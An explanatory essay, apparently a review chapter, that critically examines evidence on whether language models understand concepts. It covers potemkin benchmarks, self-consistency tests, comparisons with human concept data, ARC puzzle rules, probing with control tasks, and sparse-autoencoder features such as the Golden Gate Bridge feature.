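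Other errors may have little to do with the concept. One haiku began with a gap followed by the word "man", so GPT-4o had to supply four syllables. Tokens don't correspond to syllables, so a model may know the 5-7-5 rule but miscount. We wouldn't conclude from this mistake that a person misunderstood what a haiku is. Game theory tasks raise a similar problem. Some prompts asked for a 3×3 table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a fixed number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse). Gemini 2.0 failed all nine of the game theory generation tasks and GPT-4o failed seven. Each failed only two of the eleven tasks that asked for examples of biases, which require no arithmetic. Numbers this small are only suggestive, but they are consistent with part of the potemkin rate coming from poor calculation and losing track of constraints.

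One could reply that understanding a concept should include having the skills needed to use it. This is reasonable for the triangle inequality, which can't be applied without comparing lengths. It is less convincing for the rule that no payoff may repeat, which isn't part of any concept in game theory.

The correct answers are also more certain for some concepts than for others. Mathematics determines whether a strategy is dominant, but psychologists have to judge whether a young man who worries that his girlfriend hides her phone shows "naive cynicism". When they disagree two to one, the majority's answer counts as correct. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the game theory examples and 41% of the bias examples. It may understand biases badly, or many of the posts may have had no clear answer. Comparing the model's disagreements with the psychologists to their disagreements with each other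 would help to separate these explanations.

The most serious gap is that nobody gave the same questions to people. To argue that the tasks were not simply too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of errors that people who understood the concepts would not make. But they chose these examples to make that point, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. I expect most adults would beat GPT-4o on the triangle and uncle tasks, but I'm much less sure how they would do on the Reddit posts, or on payoff tables without pencil and paper. A fair comparison would count how often people misapply a concept they have just defined correctly. The physics test suggests that they sometimes would.

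### Asking a model to check its own answers

A model might misapply a concept because it consistently follows a slightly wrong rule, or because it follows no stable rule. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each one was an instance of the concept. A model might, for example, offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and later classify the pair as a non-instance. A model's incoherence score is the share of examples on which its two judgments differ, doubled as before. The average score was 0.22, so the models' judgments conflicted in 11% of cases.

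A model with a consistent but wrong rule would score 0 on this test, so low incoherence doesn't establish understanding. Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, failed every game theory generation task it was scored on, but its incoherence score for game theory was only 0.06. It may have approved of its own bad examples, which would explain both results, but the two tests used different prompts, so they can't confirm this. High incoherence is also ambiguous, because the test would record a contradiction without showing which answer was wrong. When GPT-4o wrote "soft" and then denied that it rhymed with "out", the denial was correct and the error was in the writing.

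The researchers also built an automated test that doesn't need human labels. It works as follows:

1. A model answers a question from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions.
2. If the answer is right, the model writes five new questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each new question, and then also writes a version of the answer with a subtle error in it.
4. In separate prompts, the same model grades the original answers and the altered ones.

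A model that understands the concept should accept its original answers and reject the altered ones. Each failure to do so counts as a potemkin. The models failed 31% of the time, which after doubling gives a potemkin rate of 0.62.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true rate. They argue that when a model rejects its own answer, it reveals a misunderstanding either in the answer, if that was wrong, or in the grading, if the answer was right. The true rate could be higher because the test misses cases in which the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it.

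One difficulty is that in their own illustration, a Claude model applied the concept correctly and failed only to recognise that it had. The model was asked how two people are related if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers. It answered "third cousins" and then graded this as wrong. The answer was right, because the brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren, who include these two people, are third cousins.

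Calling this a misunderstanding is defensible, but a wrong grade can have other causes. The grading prompt required an accepted answer to be completely correct, including its reasoning, so a model might reject a correct answer over a small flaw in the explanation. The question might have been ambiguous, since the model wrote it. When altering an answer to make it wrong, the model might have failed to introduce a real error and then rightly accepted the result. The test shows that something went wrong in about 31% of cases, but not that models misapply concepts at least 31% of the time, let alone 62%.

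The table gives the results for all five measures as plain percentages, without the doubling.

| Model | Classification wrong | Generation wrong | Editing wrong | Disagreed with own example | Unexpected grade in automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 | 25 |
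| o1-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8 | 33 |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.5 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 | 9.5 | 41 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6.5 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 4.5 | 43 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 contradicted their own examples far more often than any other model, but they have two of the three lowest rates in the automated test. Across the nine models, the correlation between the last two columns is about −0.5. This could be chance with so few models, but two measures of the same weakness should be positively correlated.

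The tests differ in several ways that might explain this. The incoherence test used rhymes, payoff tables and biases, while the automated test used exam subjects, where models have seen a lot of similar material. The incoherence test also requires a model to write examples that it will later recognise, and the automated test requires it to detect a subtle error in an otherwise good answer. A model that accepted everything would get half of the grades wrong. Gemini got 43% wrong, which is close to that, so it may have graded leniently. Claude 3.5's incoherence score for game theory was 1.04, slightly worse than guessing, although it was better than any other model at generating game theory examples. We can't tell from the scores alone whether it wrote bad examples or misjudged good ones. For now it is better to treat the two scores as measures of separate skills than to combine them into a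 single measure of understanding.

### Producing compared with judging

Peter West and colleagues described a related gap in 2023, in *The Generative AI Paradox*. Most people find it easier to judge good work than to produce it. West and colleagues suggested that the opposite may be true of generative models, because they are trained directly to produce what experts produce. They had models generate text and images, and tested their understanding by asking them to choose the right output from several options or to answer questions about what they had generated. The models could outperform people at generating but consistently did worse on the tests of understanding.

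The potemkin benchmark compares how well models define a concept with how well they use it, both in producing examples and in judging them. Its results don't clearly support the paradox or count against it. GPT-4o was better at judging its rhyme than at writing it, whereas West and colleagues' work would suggest the opposite. Across the benchmark, models made more errors in generation (40%) than in classification (27.5%), but guessing helps only with classification, and once the researchers correct for this, generation looks like the easier task. West and colleagues at least compared the models with people, so they could show that the gap was unusual.

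*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, July 2026) suggests that newer models still have trouble judging whether a definition is correct. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each, deleting a phrase from some and swapping related words into others. For example, the standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare parts that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the false version omits the quoted phrase. In another definition, the "terms" used to describe a field became the "relation" used to describe it. The researchers then asked five models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, whether each definition was correct.

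Most of the models caught the subtle errors but failed to recognise the official definitions, the opposite of what Ejaz and colleagues expected. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 96.2% of the false definitions but also 83.7% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted definitions most often, approving 74.6% of the correct ones and 37% of the false ones. The average of each model's accuracy on the correct definitions and its accuracy on the false ones ranged from 56% to 69%. A model that rejected every definition would score 50%.

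These are poor results for models that can nearly always write an acceptable definition. In the samples of explanations the researchers read, most models had usually invented a fault in the correct definitions they rejected. GPT-5.2 with reasoning more often made an accurate criticism but applied too strict a standard. Sometimes a model's knowledge led it to miss a real fault. GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened definition of standby redundancy after restating it with the missing "primary element" restored.

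However, the prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print has a space for the definition but not for the term. If the models didn't see the term, they had to guess what the text was supposed to define, and rejecting it would often be sensible. Deleting a phrase also doesn't always make a definition false. Most engineers would probably accept the shortened definition of standby redundancy in conversation. The study used only one wording of the prompt and tested whether models can judge definitions, not whether they can apply the terms to real software.

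A model that tends to reject whatever it checks is a problem for any test in which it acts as the judge. It will reject many of its own correct answers, and an automated potemkin test will count every rejection as a misunderstanding. Reward models face a similar risk, since they can judge well on average and still misjudge particular kinds of answer.

### New rules and newer models

The models in the potemkin benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one appears to have published a rerun of its 32 concepts on models from 2026. The closest thing to a replication is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which applies the same idea to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

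For 400 of these puzzles, they also asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to use the rule in five other ways. The models had to write a program that carries out the rule, sort correct pairs of grids from incorrect ones, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one. They solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in their ordinary form but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, the models passed all five tests on 1% to 8%. The new puzzles were harder, but developers are also known to have trained at least some models on the older ones, which may have raised the earlier scores.

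We should expect some of this drop from arithmetic alone. A model that passed each of five independent tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether five different uses of a rule reveal more failures than one use repeated five times. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had earlier passed everything, asking for different uses exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for repetition. Without the task of inventing a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. So on these puzzles GPT-5.4 was somewhat unreliable at everything, and there is only weak evidence of a further gap between one use of a rule and another. Beger and colleagues also ran most of the models with little time for reasoning, which may have made them less reliable.

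They also looked at cases where a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer elsewhere, and found that the program agreed with the answer only 21.1% of the time. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a program that is right about a grid must disagree with a wrong answer about the same grid, so choosing these cases largely guarantees low agreement. A more informative measure would be how often models made a mistake after writing a correct program.

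In the sorting task, the models easily spotted most pairs that a computer had corrupted, but they often accepted errors made by people, including between 47% and 71% of those on the new puzzles. People's errors usually come from a plausible but wrong reading of the rule, or from a small slip in applying it, so they are a harder test of whether a model has grasped exactly what the rule requires. A potemkin benchmark of such near misses would be more demanding than one that mixes them with obvious non-examples.

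Defining a concept was by far the easiest task in the original benchmark, but it was among the hardest in the ARC puzzles. On the new puzzles, the models wrote a correct program only 6% to 25% of the time, but worked backwards correctly from a grid 29% to 71% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Beger and colleagues checked each program on many grids and each backwards answer on only one, and a program has to be more exact than a sentence. The reversal still makes sense, because thousands of texts define a haiku or a Nash equilibrium, but no text defines a rule that someone has just invented, so a model has to work it out before stating it.

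## How model concepts compare with human concepts

A model may have memorized a definition, so comparing its concepts with ours requires methods that don't depend on definitions. Psychologists already had such methods, because most people use the word "furniture" easily but would struggle to define it. They ask people to rate how similar two things are, pick the odd one out of three, rate how typical a robin or a penguin is as a bird, or rate features of a word, such as how strongly they associate it with a smell. Thousands of these answers together show which things people treat as alike and in what respects. Researchers can ask a model the same questions, or measure distances between its internal vectors, and compare the resulting pattern with the human one.

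### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, the third item affects how people see the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third item is a table, because both are food. If the third item is wine, people may pair milk with wine instead.

Researchers can turn these choices into a map of concepts. They give each object a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the map, and a program adjusts the numbers until they predict the choices. If s_ij measures how well the numbers for objects *i* and *j* match, the probability that someone pairs *i* with *j* and rejects *k* is:

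exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk))

The program's dimensions come without labels, so researchers interpret each one by looking at the objects that score highest on it, which might all be foods or all be tools.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects from text-only models and multimodal models, which also process images. The resulting map had 66 dimensions that the researchers could interpret, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human data. The standard human collection, THINGS, also holds 4.7 million judgments, from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models in Du and colleagues' study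 matched human choices more consistently than the text-only models.

Du and colleagues also found that the models' maps aligned with activity in brain regions that respond mainly to bodies, faces or places. A system that only separated people from places would match these regions to some extent, so the alignment is impressive only if it is much closer than such a system's would be.

People often disagree about which of three items is the odd one out, which limits how accurately any method can predict their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts the limit at about 67.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Predictions based on vectors from Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell below that limit.

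Results from one task may also not carry over to another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) derived maps from three kinds of answers: which features things have, which of three things is the odd one out, and how similar two things are. The three human maps resembled one another. The model's feature and odd-one-out maps captured 89% and 80% of the variance in the corresponding human maps. But its map from similarity ratings captured only 51% of the variance in the human ratings, and 14% of the variance in the human odd-one-out map. Perhaps the model had no stable set of concepts behind its answers, or perhaps models of that period were bad at giving ratings on a scale. Either way, Du and colleagues' result is evidence about odd-one-out choices, and we can't assume that other tasks would give the same map.

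### Features that text conveys less well

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and four language models rated about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions. Seven of the dimensions, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, don't involve a particular sense or movement. Six are about the senses, and five are about actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or legs. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

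The researchers compared each model's ratings with those of individual people and used the agreement between two people as the benchmark. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory dimensions, they found no evidence that the models fell below this benchmark. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. For "flower", for example, the models' ratings were closer to people's on pleasantness than on bodily experience.

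However, GPT-4 accounted for all six of the successes on the senses and movement. On 13 of the 18 dimensions, it was about as close to a typical person as another person would be, so there doesn't seem to be a fixed limit on what these models can match. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the correlation with human ratings of how much people experience things by sight rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. For actions with the foot or leg, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58.

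Xu and colleagues suggest that learning from images helped. The more closely a dimension was tied to sight, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for only 26%. The developers changed much else between these models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images. The researchers offer two possible explanations for the gap in movement. People may write less about how their bodies move, or movement features may depend more on having a body. If the first is right, better text could narrow the gap.

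The prompt for excitement is also a problem because it asked the models how exciting "human beings think each word is". A model can answer this by predicting what people would say, whatever its own concept is like. A person who has never seen a sunset could likewise learn that others find it striking. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that people born blind have colour concepts similar to those of sighted people.

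Newer models still differ from people when they have to list a concept's properties themselves. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 models, two experiments in which people had listed properties of abstract concepts. People's lists for such concepts draw heavily on bodily sensations, emotions and social situations, and the models' lists consistently did so much less. The researchers also examined Google's Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features, and found some features related to these kinds of experience. The models may therefore represent such information but use it less than people do when listing properties.

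### Categories and their typical members

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combines human ratings from three studies of that decade, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compares them with vectors from more than 40 models. It excludes closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the researchers couldn't access their vectors.

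The researchers first sorted each model's vectors into groups and measured how well these matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and 0.55 for vectors from each model's best layer. To measure typicality, they compared how close different items' vectors were to the vector for their category, such as "robin" and "penguin" to "bird". The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.15 for most text-generating models. BERT, a much smaller and older model designed to analyse text rather than write it, reached 0.38.

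The models therefore matched broad categories much better than typicality. But Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, matched the categories about as well as modern models did, so a good match on this test evidently doesn't require much understanding. The typicality result is also hard to interpret, because BERT came closest to people but is far worse at explaining or applying concepts than the large models it beat. The strongest correlations came from input vectors, which represent a word before the model has processed it. A model might still judge typicality well when asked, but Shani and colleagues didn't test this.

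They also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. They score a way of grouping items by adding two quantities:

score = bits needed to specify the groups + average squared distance from the centre of the group

Lower scores are better. Eight items in two groups of four need 1 bit each, because one yes-or-no answer identifies an item's group. Putting each item in its own group takes 3 bits per item but leaves no spread within groups. Human categories scored worse than the groups made from the models' vectors. However, spread is measured by distances between vectors in the model's own space, and the method that formed the groups is designed to make those distances small. We should therefore expect human categories to score worse even if people and models had equally rich concepts.

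### Correct answers from unintended rules

Puzzles make it possible to compare the rules people and models use, as well as how they group things. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles in the style of ARC. Each puzzle is built around one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and is meant to be easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved only 25% of them. Beger and colleagues asked each model for the completed grid and the rule behind it, then compared the responses with those that people recruited online had given in an earlier study.

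In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest. The models received the grids as text, with an arbitrary number for each colour, and the order of these numbers happened to make Claude's rule fit all the examples and give the right answer for the test grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This fitted the examples but failed on the test grid.

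A few examples can fit many rules, and a single test grid eliminates only some of them. Claude's answer gets the same score as one from someone who saw that the colour was in the middle. To tell the rules apart, the researchers read the explanations and judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the examples, or wrong. The table gives the results as percentages, for models that could also run code.

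| Solver | Correct grids from text | Correct grids from images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | about 19 |
| People | not tested | 73 | about 7 |

The comparison in the last column is less fair than it looks, because the models solved the puzzles as text and people solved them as images. People never saw the numbers that stood for colours, so they couldn't have based a rule on them. Beger and colleagues accept that people given the same text might take similar shortcuts, but say they are questioning the inference from a high score to human-like reasoning. The human figure is also uncertain, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human share of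 such rules would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than the one in the table.

With images, the models often found the intended rule but failed to draw the correct grid. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the image puzzles but got only 29.2% of the grids right, and for Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Judging by the scores alone would therefore overestimate how often the models found the intended rule in text and underestimate it in images.

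This method relies on models describing their rules accurately. In more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the stated rule matched the grid the model produced. That is reassuring, but a model could reach an answer another way and then describe a rule that fits it.

Newer models solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles, but Beger and colleagues haven't repeated their analysis of rules on these models. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and badly on counting (33%) and on telling same from different (36%). It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

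If, for each puzzle, the model either had the right rule or got every grid wrong, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If it had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, whatever the puzzle, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The actual figure lies between the two, which suggests that the model applied some rules reliably and others only partly. We can't tell from the scores how many errors came from a partly wrong rule and how many from slips in applying a correct one. Mondorf and colleagues didn't report how people do on the new puzzles.

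### Whether understanding must be human-like

We can see a difference between model and human concepts as a defect or as a sign that models understand things differently. Beger and colleagues think models need to grasp human abstractions to explain themselves and work well with people. But they also welcome non-human reasoning for some tasks, such as finding new patterns in protein sequences.

Claude's rule for the middle colour is defective because it would pick a different colour if the colours were renumbered, and the numbering is irrelevant to the puzzle. We can establish this without knowing how people solve it. For the same puzzle, o3's rule was to return the middle element of a list, and it included a formula for that element's position. Few people would put it that way, but the rule works for any colours, and the researchers counted it as the intended one. Changing irrelevant details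 is therefore a better test of a rule than checking whether its wording sounds human.

It is less clear that a model should share our sense of which examples of a concept are typical. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know both are equally odd. These ratings reflect something about how people think, but they aren't part of what makes a number odd. A model that gave every odd number the same rating would still understand oddness. But a sense of what is typical is useful in conversation, since a person who asks for a picture of a bird probably doesn't expect a penguin.

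For other concepts, human judgment helps determine the right answer. There is no fact about whether a bookend is furniture apart from how people use the word. A model that consistently sorted such cases differently from us would have a different concept, and would be wrong about what "furniture" means. So it matters which kind of concept we are testing. A model can reach the right answers about triangles by a route no person would take, but it has much less room to differ from people on "furniture" or "overreacting".

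Even when a non-human concept works, it makes a model harder to examine, because exams designed for people can miss mistakes that people don't make. This is a good practical reason to want human-like concepts, but it doesn't make them necessary for understanding. Word2Vec's groups match human categories well, which shows that human-like concepts aren't sufficient for understanding either.

Some differences may also come from how researchers label the concepts. Mondorf and colleagues measured how often two puzzles that shared a label had more similar activations in Qwen3.5-27B than two that didn't, where chance is 50%. At the layer with the clearest grouping, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles that shared an operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, and 64.5% for those that shared one of the 16 intended concepts, such as "inside and outside". The figure for operations was still 71.6%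 when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. A person might reasonably sort the puzzles by operation too, so this isn't clearly a failure to find the right concept. The result is also only a correlation, and the model may not use these groups to solve puzzles. To test this, Mondorf and colleagues suggest shifting the activations for one puzzle towards another group and checking whether the model then applies that group's operation.

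## Finding and testing a concept inside a model

Suppose that a certain pattern appears in a model's activations whenever the model reads a haiku. The pattern may be the model's way of representing haikus. But it may respond to any short poem about nature, or have no effect on anything the model writes. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities with a series of stricter and stricter tests:

1. The activations carry the information, so we can tell from them whether the text is a haiku.
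2. The same pattern responds to haikus in all their forms, including haikus in Japanese and haikus about traffic.
3. It responds to little else, and in particular not to three-line poems with the wrong number of syllables.
4. Changing the pattern changes the model's behaviour as predicted. Strengthening it might make the model write haikus.
5. The model uses the pattern in the task at hand, so removing it while the model judges a poem makes the judgement worse.

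The philosopher Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The first two criteria match the first and last tests in the list. The tests in between help settle which property the pattern carries information about.

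The third criterion is meant to help explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it treated "waltzes" as a verb. If so, the activations should mark "waltzes" as a verb, and changing them to mark it as a noun should make BERT classify the sentence as grammatical.

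*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation too closely to particular tasks, arguing that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It also drops the criterion about misrepresentation. For potemkins, however, the tie to tasks is an advantage, because defining a haiku and recognising one are different tasks, and a model might use a representation of haikus in only one of them.

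### Reading a concept with a probe

Researchers usually test for information with a probe. To build one for haikus, they collect poems, label each as a haiku or not, run the model on every poem and save the activations from one layer. They then train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations, while the model's own weights stay fixed. For a linear probe, the formula is:

label probabilities = softmax(A*h* + b)

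Here *h* is the vector of activations, A holds a row of weights for each label, and b holds a constant that is added to each label's score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does when a model chooses its next token. Training adjusts A and b to give the correct labels a higher probability. The researchers then test the probe on poems it hasn't seen. With only two labels, the probe in effect measures how far *h* lies along a single direction.

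A probe's success might reflect what the probe has learned rather than anything the model has computed. A poem's text contains everything needed to tell whether it is a haiku, so any activations that preserve the text also preserve this information. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from such activations.

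Hewitt and Liang's solution is to give the probe a second task that has nothing to do with language. They first trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

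| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the largest one learned arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise labels.

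A probe can memorise a label for "dog" only if the activations show that the word is "dog". The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, which is a weakness of the method. This seems to matter in a case from *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a method that uses prompts to extract information reached 74.48% on random labels. That score made it look less selective than the alternatives, although a different check had suggested the opposite.

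Random labels also can't rule out every shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But a probe trained to tell haikus from sonnets could succeed by using the number of lines. The number of lines would be no help with random labels, so the probe's selectivity would be high even if the activations contained nothing about syllables.

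Researchers can address this by designing the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A similar precaution for haikus would be to compare them with other three-line poems.

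### Splitting activations into features

A probe finds only the concepts that researchers have thought of and labelled, while sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They are based on the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations, and fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If so, individual neurons will usually respond to a mixture of things, and researchers have to separate the directions.

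In 2024, Anthropic showed that this could work on a large commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each works in two steps. The encoder computes how active every feature is:

f_i(*x*) = max(0, w_i · *x* + b_i)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations, *x*, by adding up the directions d_i of the active features:

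*x̂* = b + Σ f_i(*x*) d_i

Training looks for the encoder and decoder that make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ f_i(*x*) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, so many features could be combined in countless ways to rebuild the same activations. The penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the feature activations tiny and the directions very long.

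The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on the model and partly on the penalty. For example, an autoencoder can build the vector (1, 1) from two features, one pointing along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It can also use one diagonal feature with an activation of about 1.41. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, but the single feature incurs a smaller penalty. If the two axes stood for "red" and "triangle", an autoencoder trained on many red triangles might therefore learn a "red triangle" feature, even if the model handled colour and shape separately.

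In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Most features didn't correspond to any one neuron. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Nearly all the passages that most strongly activate one feature in the largest autoencoder mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature clearly carries information about the bridge. To see whether it responds to the bridge in different forms, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every example, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers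 had trained the autoencoder only on text.

The examples are impressively varied, but there are few of them, and one, an encyclopedia's opening sentence, names the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds to its concept, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about that concept. A harder test would use hundreds of indirect descriptions of the bridge, such as a tourist's account of walking across to Marin County in the fog.

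To test whether the feature responds to little besides the bridge, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 passages that activated it, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Passages that activated the feature strongly matched the bridge very well. Weaker activations also came from passages about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The researchers checked a number of the grades by hand, a sensible precaution because models can be unreliable judges.

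A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge, so its name gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues had already argued that strong activations affect behaviour most. They also suggested that an activation's strength might reflect how confident the model is that the bridge is relevant. A commenter on the post proposes ignoring activations below about half the maximum. This would make the feature easier to describe, but the model's later layers would still receive the weak activations and might use them. The name is accurate for strong activations but may not cover the rest.

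The best-known test of how the feature influences behaviour uses a method called steering. Researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it has none, but this time it claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge, with a beautiful orange colour and sweeping cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version altered in this way, and *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the altered model's responses began to focus on the bridge.

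Steering is much better evidence than a correlation. The researchers had interpreted the feature only from passages that activated it, and then correctly predicted how it would affect the model's answer to a question unrelated to bridges. The feature's direction can evidently push the model towards the bridge and facts about it.

But the feature never reaches ten times its normal maximum on its own, and an activation that large may have effects that ordinary ones don't. The prediction was also rather loose, since strengthening a general feature for San Francisco landmarks might make Claude talk about the bridge too. Beckmann and Queloz conclude from the experiment that the model actively exploits the feature. I think this goes too far. Steering shows that later layers can respond to the feature when it is forced on, but not whether they depend on it when Claude answers an ordinary question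 about the bridge.

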